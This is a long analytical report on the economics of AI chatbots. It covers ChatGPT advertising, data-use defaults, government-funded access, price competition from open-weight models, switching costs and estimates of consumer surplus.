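The estimate of revenue per free user is slightly too high because it includes some revenue from Go subscribers. The cost per free user is less certain. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the compute OpenAI used to run its models in 2025, at a cost of about $4 billion. If their share were 45% in 2026, each free user would cost about $7, and ads would cover between a third and a half of that.

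Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that the company spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, five times as much as the year before. Sevilla and colleagues had concluded from earlier leaks that OpenAI, like Anthropic, counts free users' compute as a marketing cost. As a rough check, an estimate of $4 billion for that compute would fit within the sales and marketing total. But only $527 million of the total went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, so OpenAI may record much of the cost of free users elsewhere.

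These figures value compute at what it costs OpenAI. If companies would pay twice as much for the same compute, each free user costs OpenAI about $10.70 a year in lost business, and ads at the $2 billion rate cover only a fifth of that. Advertising therefore makes free access cheaper for OpenAI to provide, but doesn't yet make free users as valuable as business customers.

OpenAI could close the gap by making answers cheaper to produce, charging more for ads or showing more of them. Doolpa reports that fewer than 20% of free and Go users saw an ad on a given day in March, so OpenAI had plenty of room to show more.

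Free users also bring in revenue when they upgrade. If one in a hundred moves to Plus, that brings in $2.40 a year per free user, about as much as all the ads did before the holidays. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers in the spring, according to The Next Web, and had twice as many by December. Ads may have persuaded some people to upgrade, but Codex and the wider availability of Go may have too.

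### Whose attention advertisers buy

Most ChatGPT campaigns now charge for clicks or aim for a result such as a sale, so the price of an ad depends on how likely the person is to buy. If a meal-kit company makes $40 from each new customer, and one in 50 people who click becomes a customer, the company can pay up to 80 cents a click. If one ad in 100 gets a click, OpenAI earns at most 0.8 cents per ad. At that rate, a free user would have to see about 670 ads a year, or nearly two a day, to cover their $5.33 cost.

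A student who is a tenth as likely to buy a meal kit would have to see 18 ads a day to pay for free access. OpenAI can't show that many without driving the student away, so advertising pays for free access mostly in rich countries and among people with money to spend. It does help some people who don't benefit from business sales. For example, a plant nursery would pay to reach a retired teacher who plans a garden with ChatGPT.

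Social networks earn more the longer people stay. A chatbot's costs also rise with use, and a new user can generate dozens or hundreds of costly requests a day, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use*. OpenAI gains from a longer conversation only if the extra ads earn more than the extra answers cost, and on average they don't yet. A conversation about which laptop to buy may already be profitable, while one about a poem almost certainly isn't. For now, OpenAI has more reason to get people talking about shopping than to keep them talking. If answers become much cheaper to produce, it will have a reason to do both.

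### Why Google and Meta want free users

Google earns more than $80 billion a quarter from advertising, according to The Daily Upside. At that rate, it earns in less than six days the $4.8 billion that OpenAI spends on free users in a year.

Google also loses ad revenue when someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google which washing machine to buy. If four billion people use Google's products, its advertising earns an average of about $80 a year from each. Losing a fifth of that from one person would cost Google $16, three times what OpenAI spends on an average free user. Google can therefore justify a free chatbot that earns nothing, as long as it keeps people from switching to competitors.

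This may be why Google moved more slowly on chatbot ads. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced its test, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). It already showed ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to Search Engine Journal.

Meta offers its assistant free in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and makes nearly all its money from ads in its apps. In most countries, it has used people's conversations with the assistant since December 2025 to choose the ads and posts they see in those apps. This lets Meta earn money from the conversations without putting ads in them. For example, someone who asks about hiking boots may later see ads for boots on Instagram.

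Anthropic has no advertising business and markets itself on its refusal to run ads. This appeals to people who dislike ads, but without ad revenue the company has less reason than Google or Meta to keep free users.

The companies' user numbers differ widely, but they count in different ways. OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app early that year, and Meta reported a billion monthly users of its assistant in May 2025. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once that month, so Gemini's weekly audience must be smaller than its monthly one. Anthropic doesn't publish a count, but it has roughly 40 million smaller customers, 40% as many as pay for ChatGPT.

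### Can ads change the answers?

Critics worry most that advertising will influence what the chatbot recommends. Willison called this his biggest concern about the plan. Search engines show several results that a user can compare, while a chatbot usually gives one answer in a confident tone, often to someone who has just explained their problem in detail. The Decoder considers the potential for manipulation greater than with ordinary search.

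OpenAI replies that it optimises answers only for helpfulness and keeps ads separate from them. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since subscribers bring in far more money than ads and many would leave if they stopped trusting the answers. It also says that ads have not affected its measures of users' trust, but it chose those measures and hasn't published them.

Free users can turn ads off, so outside researchers could test the promise by asking the same thousand shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers mention advertisers' brands. A consistent difference would show that the separation had failed. The test would not detect whether OpenAI had trained a model to steer all its users towards topics that sell, because both groups of accounts would get the same answers.

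The promise may also become harder to interpret. In August OpenAI said it would look for "more native" ways for businesses to deal with people in ChatGPT. An ad in a labelled box is easy to recognise, but if a user could question a shop's own assistant in the same conversation, it would be harder to tell where the answer ended and the ad began.

For now, the gain in access probably outweighs this risk for most free users. They can ignore a labelled ad, and without ads OpenAI would have more reason to lower their message limits. The balance would change if ads spread to the conversations in which people are most easily influenced, so the exclusion of health and politics matters. OpenAI has described that as a rule for the test and said it would expand as its safeguards mature.

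### Is personal data part of the price?

OpenAI's advertising system uses conversations, though advertisers don't see them, and it also collects data from advertisers. OpenAI offers advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code that a shop puts on its website to report what visitors do after clicking an ad. It also offers "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means that a company supplies a list of people it wants to reach. These tools help OpenAI show that its ads work, but they also let it connect some conversations with purchases. Users can turn off personalisation and delete their advertising data, but an ad can still depend on the current conversation.

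Training is a separate use of data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat individual accounts differently from business accounts. These were their main terms at the end of 2025:

| Provider | Individual accounts | If the user opts out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats by default, on free and paid plans | Stops training on new chats; the user keeps their chat history | No training by default |
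| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user leaves the setting on, and keeps them for up to five years | Normally deletes them from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them | No training by default |
| Google | Trains on chats by default; staff review some, which Google keeps for up to three years | Keeps new chats for up to 72 hours; the user loses their chat history | No training without the customer's permission |

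Anthropic used to train on individuals' chats only with their permission. In August 2025 it asked them to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already on. Most people don't change default settings, so this probably brought in far more data than leaving the switch off would have.

Someone on a $200 ChatGPT plan has the same data-use default as someone who pays nothing, while a firm that pays $50 a month for two Business seats is exempt. Personal data is therefore not simply the price of free access. The default depends more on the kind of customer than on how much they pay. A company has lawyers who read the terms, secrets it must protect and a choice of suppliers who will all agree to keep those secrets.

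OpenAI's and Anthropic's users can opt out of sharing their data without losing anything, so the data is more like a payment that the provider collects from people who don't object than a price for access. Google's users give up their history if they opt out. Advertising on ChatGPT's free plan is more clearly a price, because users who refuse it get fewer messages.

Defenders of these defaults argue that training on real conversations improves the model for everyone, including those who opt out, and that a model trained only on business data would be worse at answering questions about homework or a rash. This is a reasonable argument for collecting the data but a weaker one for collecting it by default, since a provider could ask users first and offer extra messages to those who agree.

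Individuals also have less protection when someone else wants their chats. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users deleted. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro accounts until late September, but not Enterprise or Edu customers.

### Governments that buy access for people

A government can pay for its residents' access, at a much lower price per person than individual subscribers pay. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed giving every UK resident ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. People familiar with the talks said Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously, partly because of the price.

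A price of £2 billion for 69 million residents is about £29 each, 88% less than the normal £240 for a year of Plus. But the government would have paid for every resident, including babies and people who never open the app. If a quarter of residents had used their subscriptions, the government would have paid about £116 per active user.

Existing subscribers would have made the deal less valuable. If three million Britons had already been paying for Plus, OpenAI would have given up £720 million a year in subscriptions and needed at least that much from the government to break even before serving anyone new. More than a third of the £2 billion would then have replaced money that people were already spending themselves.

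Estonia's AI Leap programme, which the state runs with private companies, began in September 2025. The plan was to give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities, to about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and to train 3,000 teachers. The plan for 2026 added vocational schools and a new year of pupils. Greece agreed with OpenAI, also in September 2025, to try ChatGPT Edu in some of its secondary schools.

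The best guide to the price of such deals is a contract that California State University signed in early 2025. The university paid about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu for roughly 520,000 students and staff, or about $1.80 a month each. The price per active user is higher, because the university also pays for accounts that nobody uses.

Malta has since come closest to the British idea. In 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to offer a year of ChatGPT Plus to people who complete a free course on using AI. This requirement reduces the number of unused subscriptions, because only people interested enough to finish the course get one, but it also tends to leave out those with the least time or confidence, who might gain most.

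Schools are where governments can best test whether the spending helps. OpenAI has said that researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford will follow about 20,000 Estonian students to see how ChatGPT affects their learning. OpenAI's involvement as the supplier is a reason for caution about the results. Giving every pupil access at once also leaves no similar group without it for comparison. Estonia could have learned more by starting in half its schools, chosen at random, a year before the others.

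Privacy is a strong objection to a national deal for Plus but a weak one to a deal for Edu. Plus is an individual plan, so OpenAI trains on its users' chats unless they opt out. Britain would have had to negotiate different terms or put its whole population on that default. Edu has business terms, so a pupil who moves to it from a free account gains privacy, although the school may be able to see more of what the pupil does.

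Critics also object to spending public money on one supplier. A government that puts every pupil on ChatGPT trains OpenAI's future customers at public expense, and may find it as hard to leave as US agencies did when their $1 deals ended. Supporters reply that one large contract gets a much better price than thousands of schools could, and that pupils already use chatbots, so the alternative is often a free account with fewer protections. Both arguments can be right, and a government could keep most of the discount by signing with two providers and paying only for accounts that people use. This would also give each provider a reason to make its product worth using.

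Government deals also raise concerns about manipulation, because a single company's model would answer a large part of a country's questions about politics and history. But ChatGPT's free version already reaches much of the public without government help, and a government that pays can demand tests that individual users can't. It can also ask for favourable treatment, which is a reason to publish the contract.

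Governments can fund access for people whom advertisers won't pay to reach. Under a contract like California's, a government pays $1.80 a month to give ad-free access to the student who would otherwise need to see 18 ads a day.

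## Open-weight models, falling prices and how easily buyers switch

A government or company that signs a long contract for one provider's AI models risks a rival soon selling the same thing for less. The provider wants the contract because it keeps the customer if that happens. Providers therefore need such contracts more if AI models are becoming a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price.

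Open-weight models push the market that way, because anyone with suitable hardware can download their weights (trained parameters) and run them. Many of the best-known ones come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). OpenAI and Google also release small open-weight models but keep their strongest models closed, so customers can use those only on the companies' terms.

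### Price competition

Two hypothetical providers have each spent $1 billion training models that customers can't tell apart. Both spend $1 to serve a million tokens and charge $3. If customers can switch freely, a provider that cuts its price to $2.90 takes the whole market, so the other cuts to $2.80. Each has a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $1, because a rival can profitably undercut anything higher. At $1, both cover the cost of serving but recover none of the $1 billion they each spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1883.

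Providers can charge more if customers are locked in or the models differ. If a rival charges $1 per million tokens, a model that does $1 more worth of work can sell for almost $2. A provider that wants to recover its training costs has to keep its model ahead or make it expensive for customers to leave, for example with a long contract that sets a minimum spend.

The companies that host open-weight models come close to the first example, since they sell the same models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 companies running models for others in November 2024 and 90 a year later. At least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed models had a single seller. Weighted by use, the price of an open-weight model changed in about one week in ten, compared with fewer than one week in a hundred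 for closed models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on general tests.

A company that hosts a downloaded model didn't pay to train it, so it can stay in business on a small margin. The company that trained the model can't, so it has to earn money from other sources.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that customers buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. Someone who pays for Claude Code also gets software that feeds the model the right files, runs its programs and recovers from its errors. A company gets connections to its databases, enough processors to keep answers fast, and a supplier it can sue if something goes wrong. Weights alone weren't enough for Moonshot, which paused new subscriptions in July 2026, within days of releasing Kimi K3, because it didn't have the capacity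 to serve everyone.

Taboga compares this with the spread of free software in the 1990s. Microsoft first fought the free operating system Linux and later made money running it for customers on its cloud. Free software lowered the cost of building websites, which increased demand for the databases and computing that companies still charged for. But firms whose main product had a free rival lost money. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers wrote much early free software, while a company has to pay for each large training run and may stop releasing the resulting models.

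### How fast prices fall

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices for AI models from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three classes and fitted a curve of steady decline to each class.

| Class | Price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-range | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
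| Flagship | Over $5 | No steady fall | 3% |

At the economy rate, a price of 40 cents falls to 20 cents in about 13 months. The curves fit loosely, so an individual model's price can be far from them. Sorting models by price also hides some flagship price cuts, because a flagship that drops below $5 leaves its class. Du also applies the classes inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using it as the starting point for the mid-range decline. The halving times are rough estimates, though the difference in halving times between cheap and top models is probably real.

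Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the price of a fixed level of ability, which is useful to buyers. They tracked model versions sold on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, from February 2024 to October 2026. After adjusting for ability, speed and other features, they found that prices fell by 71% a year, halving in less than seven months.

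Nearly all of that fall came from new models that did the same work for less, rather than from price cuts on existing models. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 cost $2 in April 2025. Customers had to change models to get the lower price, even if they stayed with the same provider. Providers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and the use-weighted average of those prices rose by about 11% a year. Google and DeepSeek raised the low launch prices of two popular models after customers had adopted them, much as the two-period model of lock-in predicts.

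Prices for cheap and top models move differently because their sellers face different amounts of competition. Dozens of models can sort emails or translate a menu well enough, so their sellers compete on price. Better engineering also keeps lowering the cost of serving them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

For the most demanding work, only one or two companies may have a model that can do the job, and they can charge based on what the job is worth. When a rival catches up, the old flagship loses its customers and a better model replaces it at about the same price. The price of the best model can still fall somewhat. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5 in June.

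Competition can change this quickly, as it did for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, which did about as well on tests of mathematics and science, for $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning had reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell it at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This conclusion holds only if DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss.

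Leading models also lose their position quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that only about 4% of that share remains after a year. Rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of what it loses. The company's general ability to build good models fades much more slowly, by roughly 40% to 50% a year, so a provider can keep its position by continuing to release new models. But Anthropic's commitments to buy compute run for years, and a model that earns most of its money in a few months is poorly suited to funding them unless customers have agreed to stay for the next one.

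### What OpenRouter's customers choose

Customers had not abandoned closed models by mid-2025, despite their higher prices. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost about six times as much as open-weight models on average. MIT Sloan reports from the same study that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, which would make closed models closer to eight times as expensive.

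Open-weight models have gained a great deal since then:

| Date | Closed models' share of OpenRouter tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 80% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | About two-thirds | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 31% | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | 23%, counting only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Taboga |

The late 2025 figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the June figure comes from a blog post by the investor Tunguz. The sources don't all count the same models, but the fall is clear. By Taboga's count, the four American companies' share was still 62% in January 2026, so nearly all of the fall happened within six months.

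Closed models' use on OpenRouter nearly tripled in those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but their share fell because total use grew almost eightfold. Much of the new use was probably work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices for.

Token shares also overstate how much spending has moved to open models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, the companies that train them receive about 73% of spending with a 31% share of tokens, down from 96% when their share was 80%.

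Taboga reports that Nagle and Yue estimated customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models wherever they were good enough. That is probably too high, because some customers who pay more get something the tests don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model is best at every kind of work. Programmers mostly buy models that are among the most capable, while people who use AI for translation or role-play choose much weaker ones.

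OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of a program. Most are app developers, many at young companies, and about half of the use is programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The data show how buyers behave when switching is very easy, and a large company would switch much more slowly.

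### How often companies change provider

Larger companies appear to switch much less. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year and another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. On OpenRouter, by contrast, rivals pick up most of the share that an ageing model loses.

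Menlo owns part of Anthropic and benefits if investors believe that AI companies keep their customers. But its figures also show that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

Both findings can be true because spending grew so quickly. A firm that spent $1 million with OpenAI in one year might spend $1 million with OpenAI and $2 million with Anthropic in the next. It hasn't switched providers, but OpenAI's share of its spending has fallen from 100% to a third. This pattern also fits Ramp's data on first-time buyers, which showed OpenAI losing new customers in the winter of 2025.

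Many large companies now buy from several providers. In a January 2026 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, 81% of 100 executives at very large companies said their firm used or was testing at least three model families, up from 68% the year before. Costa takes the results as evidence that models are not becoming a commodity, since companies want different models for different work. The legal AI company Harvey found that seven models beat its original system on its own tests, and that different ones were best at drafting and at preparing for trial.

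But the same habit makes price competition easier. JPMorganChase built an internal system that can use models from different companies because it doesn't want to be "beholden to any one model provider". Once a bank has approved three suppliers and connected them to one system, it can move a task from one to another without new procurement. Menlo's survey wouldn't count such a move as changing provider.

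Companies that use several models may still rely mainly on one. Demirer and colleagues, who also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month up to mid-2025. Most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use and were probably trying out the rest.

Some companies switch models when the saving is large enough. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved much of its work to DeepSeek V4 in 2026. Morales reports that its founder, Flo Crivello, said the model was as good as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet at a tenth of the cost and had saved the company millions of dollars. Lindy kept Anthropic's models for harder work such as coding.

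### What it costs to move a long conversation

One way a provider can keep customers is by caching their conversations. A model has no memory between requests, so a program resends the whole conversation with every new message. The current provider charges a lower rate for the earlier text it has cached, but a new provider has no cached copy and must process everything from the beginning.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*. They sent the same text to a DeepSeek model that already had a cached copy and to a Qwen model that didn't. They repeated this 20 times each for texts of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Every sentence contained a marker unique to that round, so that Qwen couldn't reuse text from an earlier round.

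The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as continuing with DeepSeek at the shortest length, and 25 and 26 times as much at the two longer ones. Most of the difference arose because Qwen's normal input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price and Qwen split the same text into nearly 40% more tokens.

Customers who left DeepSeek for Qwen lost DeepSeek's discount for cached copies, but Qwen charged them nothing extra for being new. Lu and colleagues therefore call the extra cost of switching the value of the incumbent's cache. When they compared the two companies with neither holding a copy, Qwen was 44% to 47% cheaper, so DeepSeek's customers would pay even more if they stayed and lost their cached copy.

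The cost of switching is small in these cases. At Qwen's list price, reading the longest conversation for the first time cost about 3 cents, compared with about a tenth of a cent to continue with DeepSeek. Switching costs more with expensive models. At GPT-6 Astra's cached rate, a tenth of its normal one, the earlier text in a 200,000-token conversation adds 20 cents to each message. A rival that charged 20% less for everything would charge $1.60 for that text in the first message and 16 cents in each one after that, so the customer would have to send 36 messages to break even.

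A customer can avoid the cost by finishing the conversation and starting the next one elsewhere. A cache therefore discourages switching for hours or days, while a signed contract can do so for years. The cache matters most for agents that keep long records and run continuously. Lu and colleagues suggest a portable discount, under which a new provider would charge less for text the customer had already paid another company to process. No provider offers one, and a provider that did would have to check the old records and give up some revenue.

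An individual on a flat-price plan doesn't pay by the token, so they wouldn't notice a cache. Leaving is hard because the chatbot draws on their old chats, saved projects and personal details, which Taboga lists among the main obstacles to switching. Copying out a few important facts takes minutes, but most people wouldn't go through two years of conversations.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of which companies investors expect cheap models to hurt. Taboga compared the days after DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3:

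| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input and output tokens | $0.55 and $2.19 | $3 and $15 |
| Price of a leading closed rival | $15 and $60 (o1-preview) | $5 and $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| S&P 500 index of American shares | Down 1.5% | Down 1.5% |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | Down 17.0% | Down 4.6% |
| Zhipu | No data | Down 35.1% |
| MiniMax, another Chinese AI company | No data | Down 17.1% |

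R1 was far cheaper than its rivals, and DeepSeek said it had spent very little on training. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, but so far they have been wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026, because people used far more AI once it became cheaper.

Kimi K3 was less of a bargain because it used more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But it added another seller near the top of the market. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell little besides their models, fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also train models but have large businesses around them, hardly fell. Contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had yet sold shares to the public, fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively.

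The pattern fits the idea that companies can still profit from what surrounds the model, but a few days of share prices are weak evidence for it. Companies were reporting results in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees collected documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that businesses choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

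IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so the developers' revenue is a poor measure of how many people use their models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer worked it out.

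The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. The committees expect Chinese developers to charge more once companies depend on their models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

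DoorDash's evidence suggests that this dependence varies by model. The company estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Because Congress was investigating it, DoorDash had a reason to make switching sound easy, but little reason to volunteer the six-month figure.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on price than on security. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it for free if the licence for the next version changes, and can look for another supplier in the meantime. But the committees warn that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that people can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Running the model on American servers keeps customers' data away from China but solves neither problem.

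Prices could still rise if the committees are right that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. Some of the recent price falls would then be temporary, and Du's argument from R1's low price would be weaker.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. That could help people who use Cursor or Airbnb, who have no easy way to find out. The investigation also looked at whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen want the United States to develop open-weight models that could compete. Taboga warns that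 a complete ban on Chinese models would weaken the pressure on American providers to keep prices down, which would affect individuals too.

### What individuals get from open-weight models

An individual can download a model, but the largest ones are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if it were compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as about 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

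Small models can run on home computers. Lu and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a laptop graphics card with four gigabytes of memory. The model took 48 seconds to process a text of about 65,000 tokens the first time and a fifth of a second when it returned to the text. A model of that size can help summarise or reword a document, but it can't replace Codex or Claude Code. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also include versions for personal devices.

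People who run a model themselves have no usage limits or ads, and no company can train on their chats. Nobody can retire the model either, so the subscribers who lost GPT-4o with 15 days' notice could have kept an open-weight model for as long as they had a computer to run it on. But they have to choose a version that fits their machine, install it and fix problems without a support line, and most people who use a chatbot for tasks like planning meals won't want to do that.

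A simpler option is to pay a company that hosts open-weight models. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A freelancer who pays by the token would save a lot by switching, but a heavy user of a flat-price plan may already have a better deal. For someone who uses the whole allowance of the $200 Claude plan, that $10 hour costs about 25 cents. Open-weight models help that person mainly when the allowance runs out or if the provider cuts it.

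Most people will use open-weight models through apps, often without knowing it. Whether they pay less depends on competition between the apps. A writing app might charge $10 a month and spend $4 of that per user on a closed model. If it switches to an open model at a tenth of the price, it saves $3.60. Its rivals can make the same change, so if users move easily between apps, competition should push the price down towards $6.40. But if users have years of documents stored in the app, its maker can keep most of the saving. Crivello described what Lindy had saved, and Airbnb's assistant was free to guests, so neither case shows that customers paid less.

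Open-weight models can also benefit people who never use them, because closed providers have to respond to the competition. Altman has said that OpenAI is looking for ways to help users "get more value for less spend". Subscribers on a flat fee are more likely to get a better model or a higher usage limit than a lower price.

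## Who gains: measured use and value for individuals, employees and firms

When a subscriber gets a better model for the same fee, the gain doesn't appear in any company's revenue. Economists have tried to estimate this gain by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI.

### What AI is worth to its users

Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion in revenue that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Users therefore gained nearly $14 for every dollar of that revenue.

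According to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on an economics blog, Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied 82 million users by the $98 the average user wanted for going without AI for a month, then by 12 months.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. Across the sample, the share who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve. For example, if a quarter of people refuse $100, AI is worth more than $100 a month to a quarter of users. The area under the curve is the average monthly value per user.

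People who give up AI also save any fee they pay, and their answers should account for that. Someone who gets $50 of value a month from a $20 plan has a consumer surplus of $30, so they should accept any monthly payment above that to give it up.

| Estimate for | Average value per user, per month | Median value | American users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | | 82 million | $97 billion |
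| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly less than in March | | More than 122 million | $183 billion |

The July 2026 surplus comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, and the number of users is calculated from it. The average value per user was $98 in both of the first two rows, so the increase in surplus between them came entirely from more users. Both rows may rely on the same survey, since Collis dated the survey to the end of 2024 in a set of slides and the later paper dates the $98 to July 2025. From July 2025 to March 2026, most of the growth came from people valuing AI more. After March, the number of users kept rising while the average value slipped, perhaps because newcomers use AI less.

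Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with about $14 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, a forecast by the research firm Gartner. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's consumer revenue was running at about $25 billion a year, and Anthropic's subscriptions, including companies' seats, at about $15 billion. Even this combined $40 billion of worldwide revenue is less than a quarter of the surplus in the United States alone.

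Most of the surplus goes to a minority of users. Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, so in March 2026 the lower half together got at most $8 billion of the $172 billion, under 5%. The calculation counts the 12% who refused even $500 at $500 each, which accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The estimate is too low if these users would want thousands of dollars, and too high if some refused because they didn't take the offer seriously, which is possible because nobody in the survey had to go without AI to collect the money.

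The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that Brynjolfsson also has a business interest in AI, as co-founder of a consulting firm. The total is best read as a rough estimate. Growth between surveys is more reliable, because the same faults probably affect every survey.

The median helps explain why providers earn so little from most individuals. Someone who values all AI tools together at $11.48 a month won't pay $20 for one of them. They might pay $8 for ChatGPT Go, or put up with ads.

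Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value AI. People who used several tools didn't value AI more than people who used one, which may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user. A person who lost ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and keep most of the benefit. The shift towards business would therefore have to reach every provider, including Google and Meta, before most individuals lost anything close to the full surplus. Frequent users would probably lose more by switching, since their median value is about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'.

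### What people do with individual accounts

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the largest study of individual use. The economists sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model classified each message by whether it was likely to be part of paid work. No person read the messages. Rewriting a complaint to a personnel department counted as work, but asking whether ice reduces pimples did not. The sample excluded company and university accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of training.

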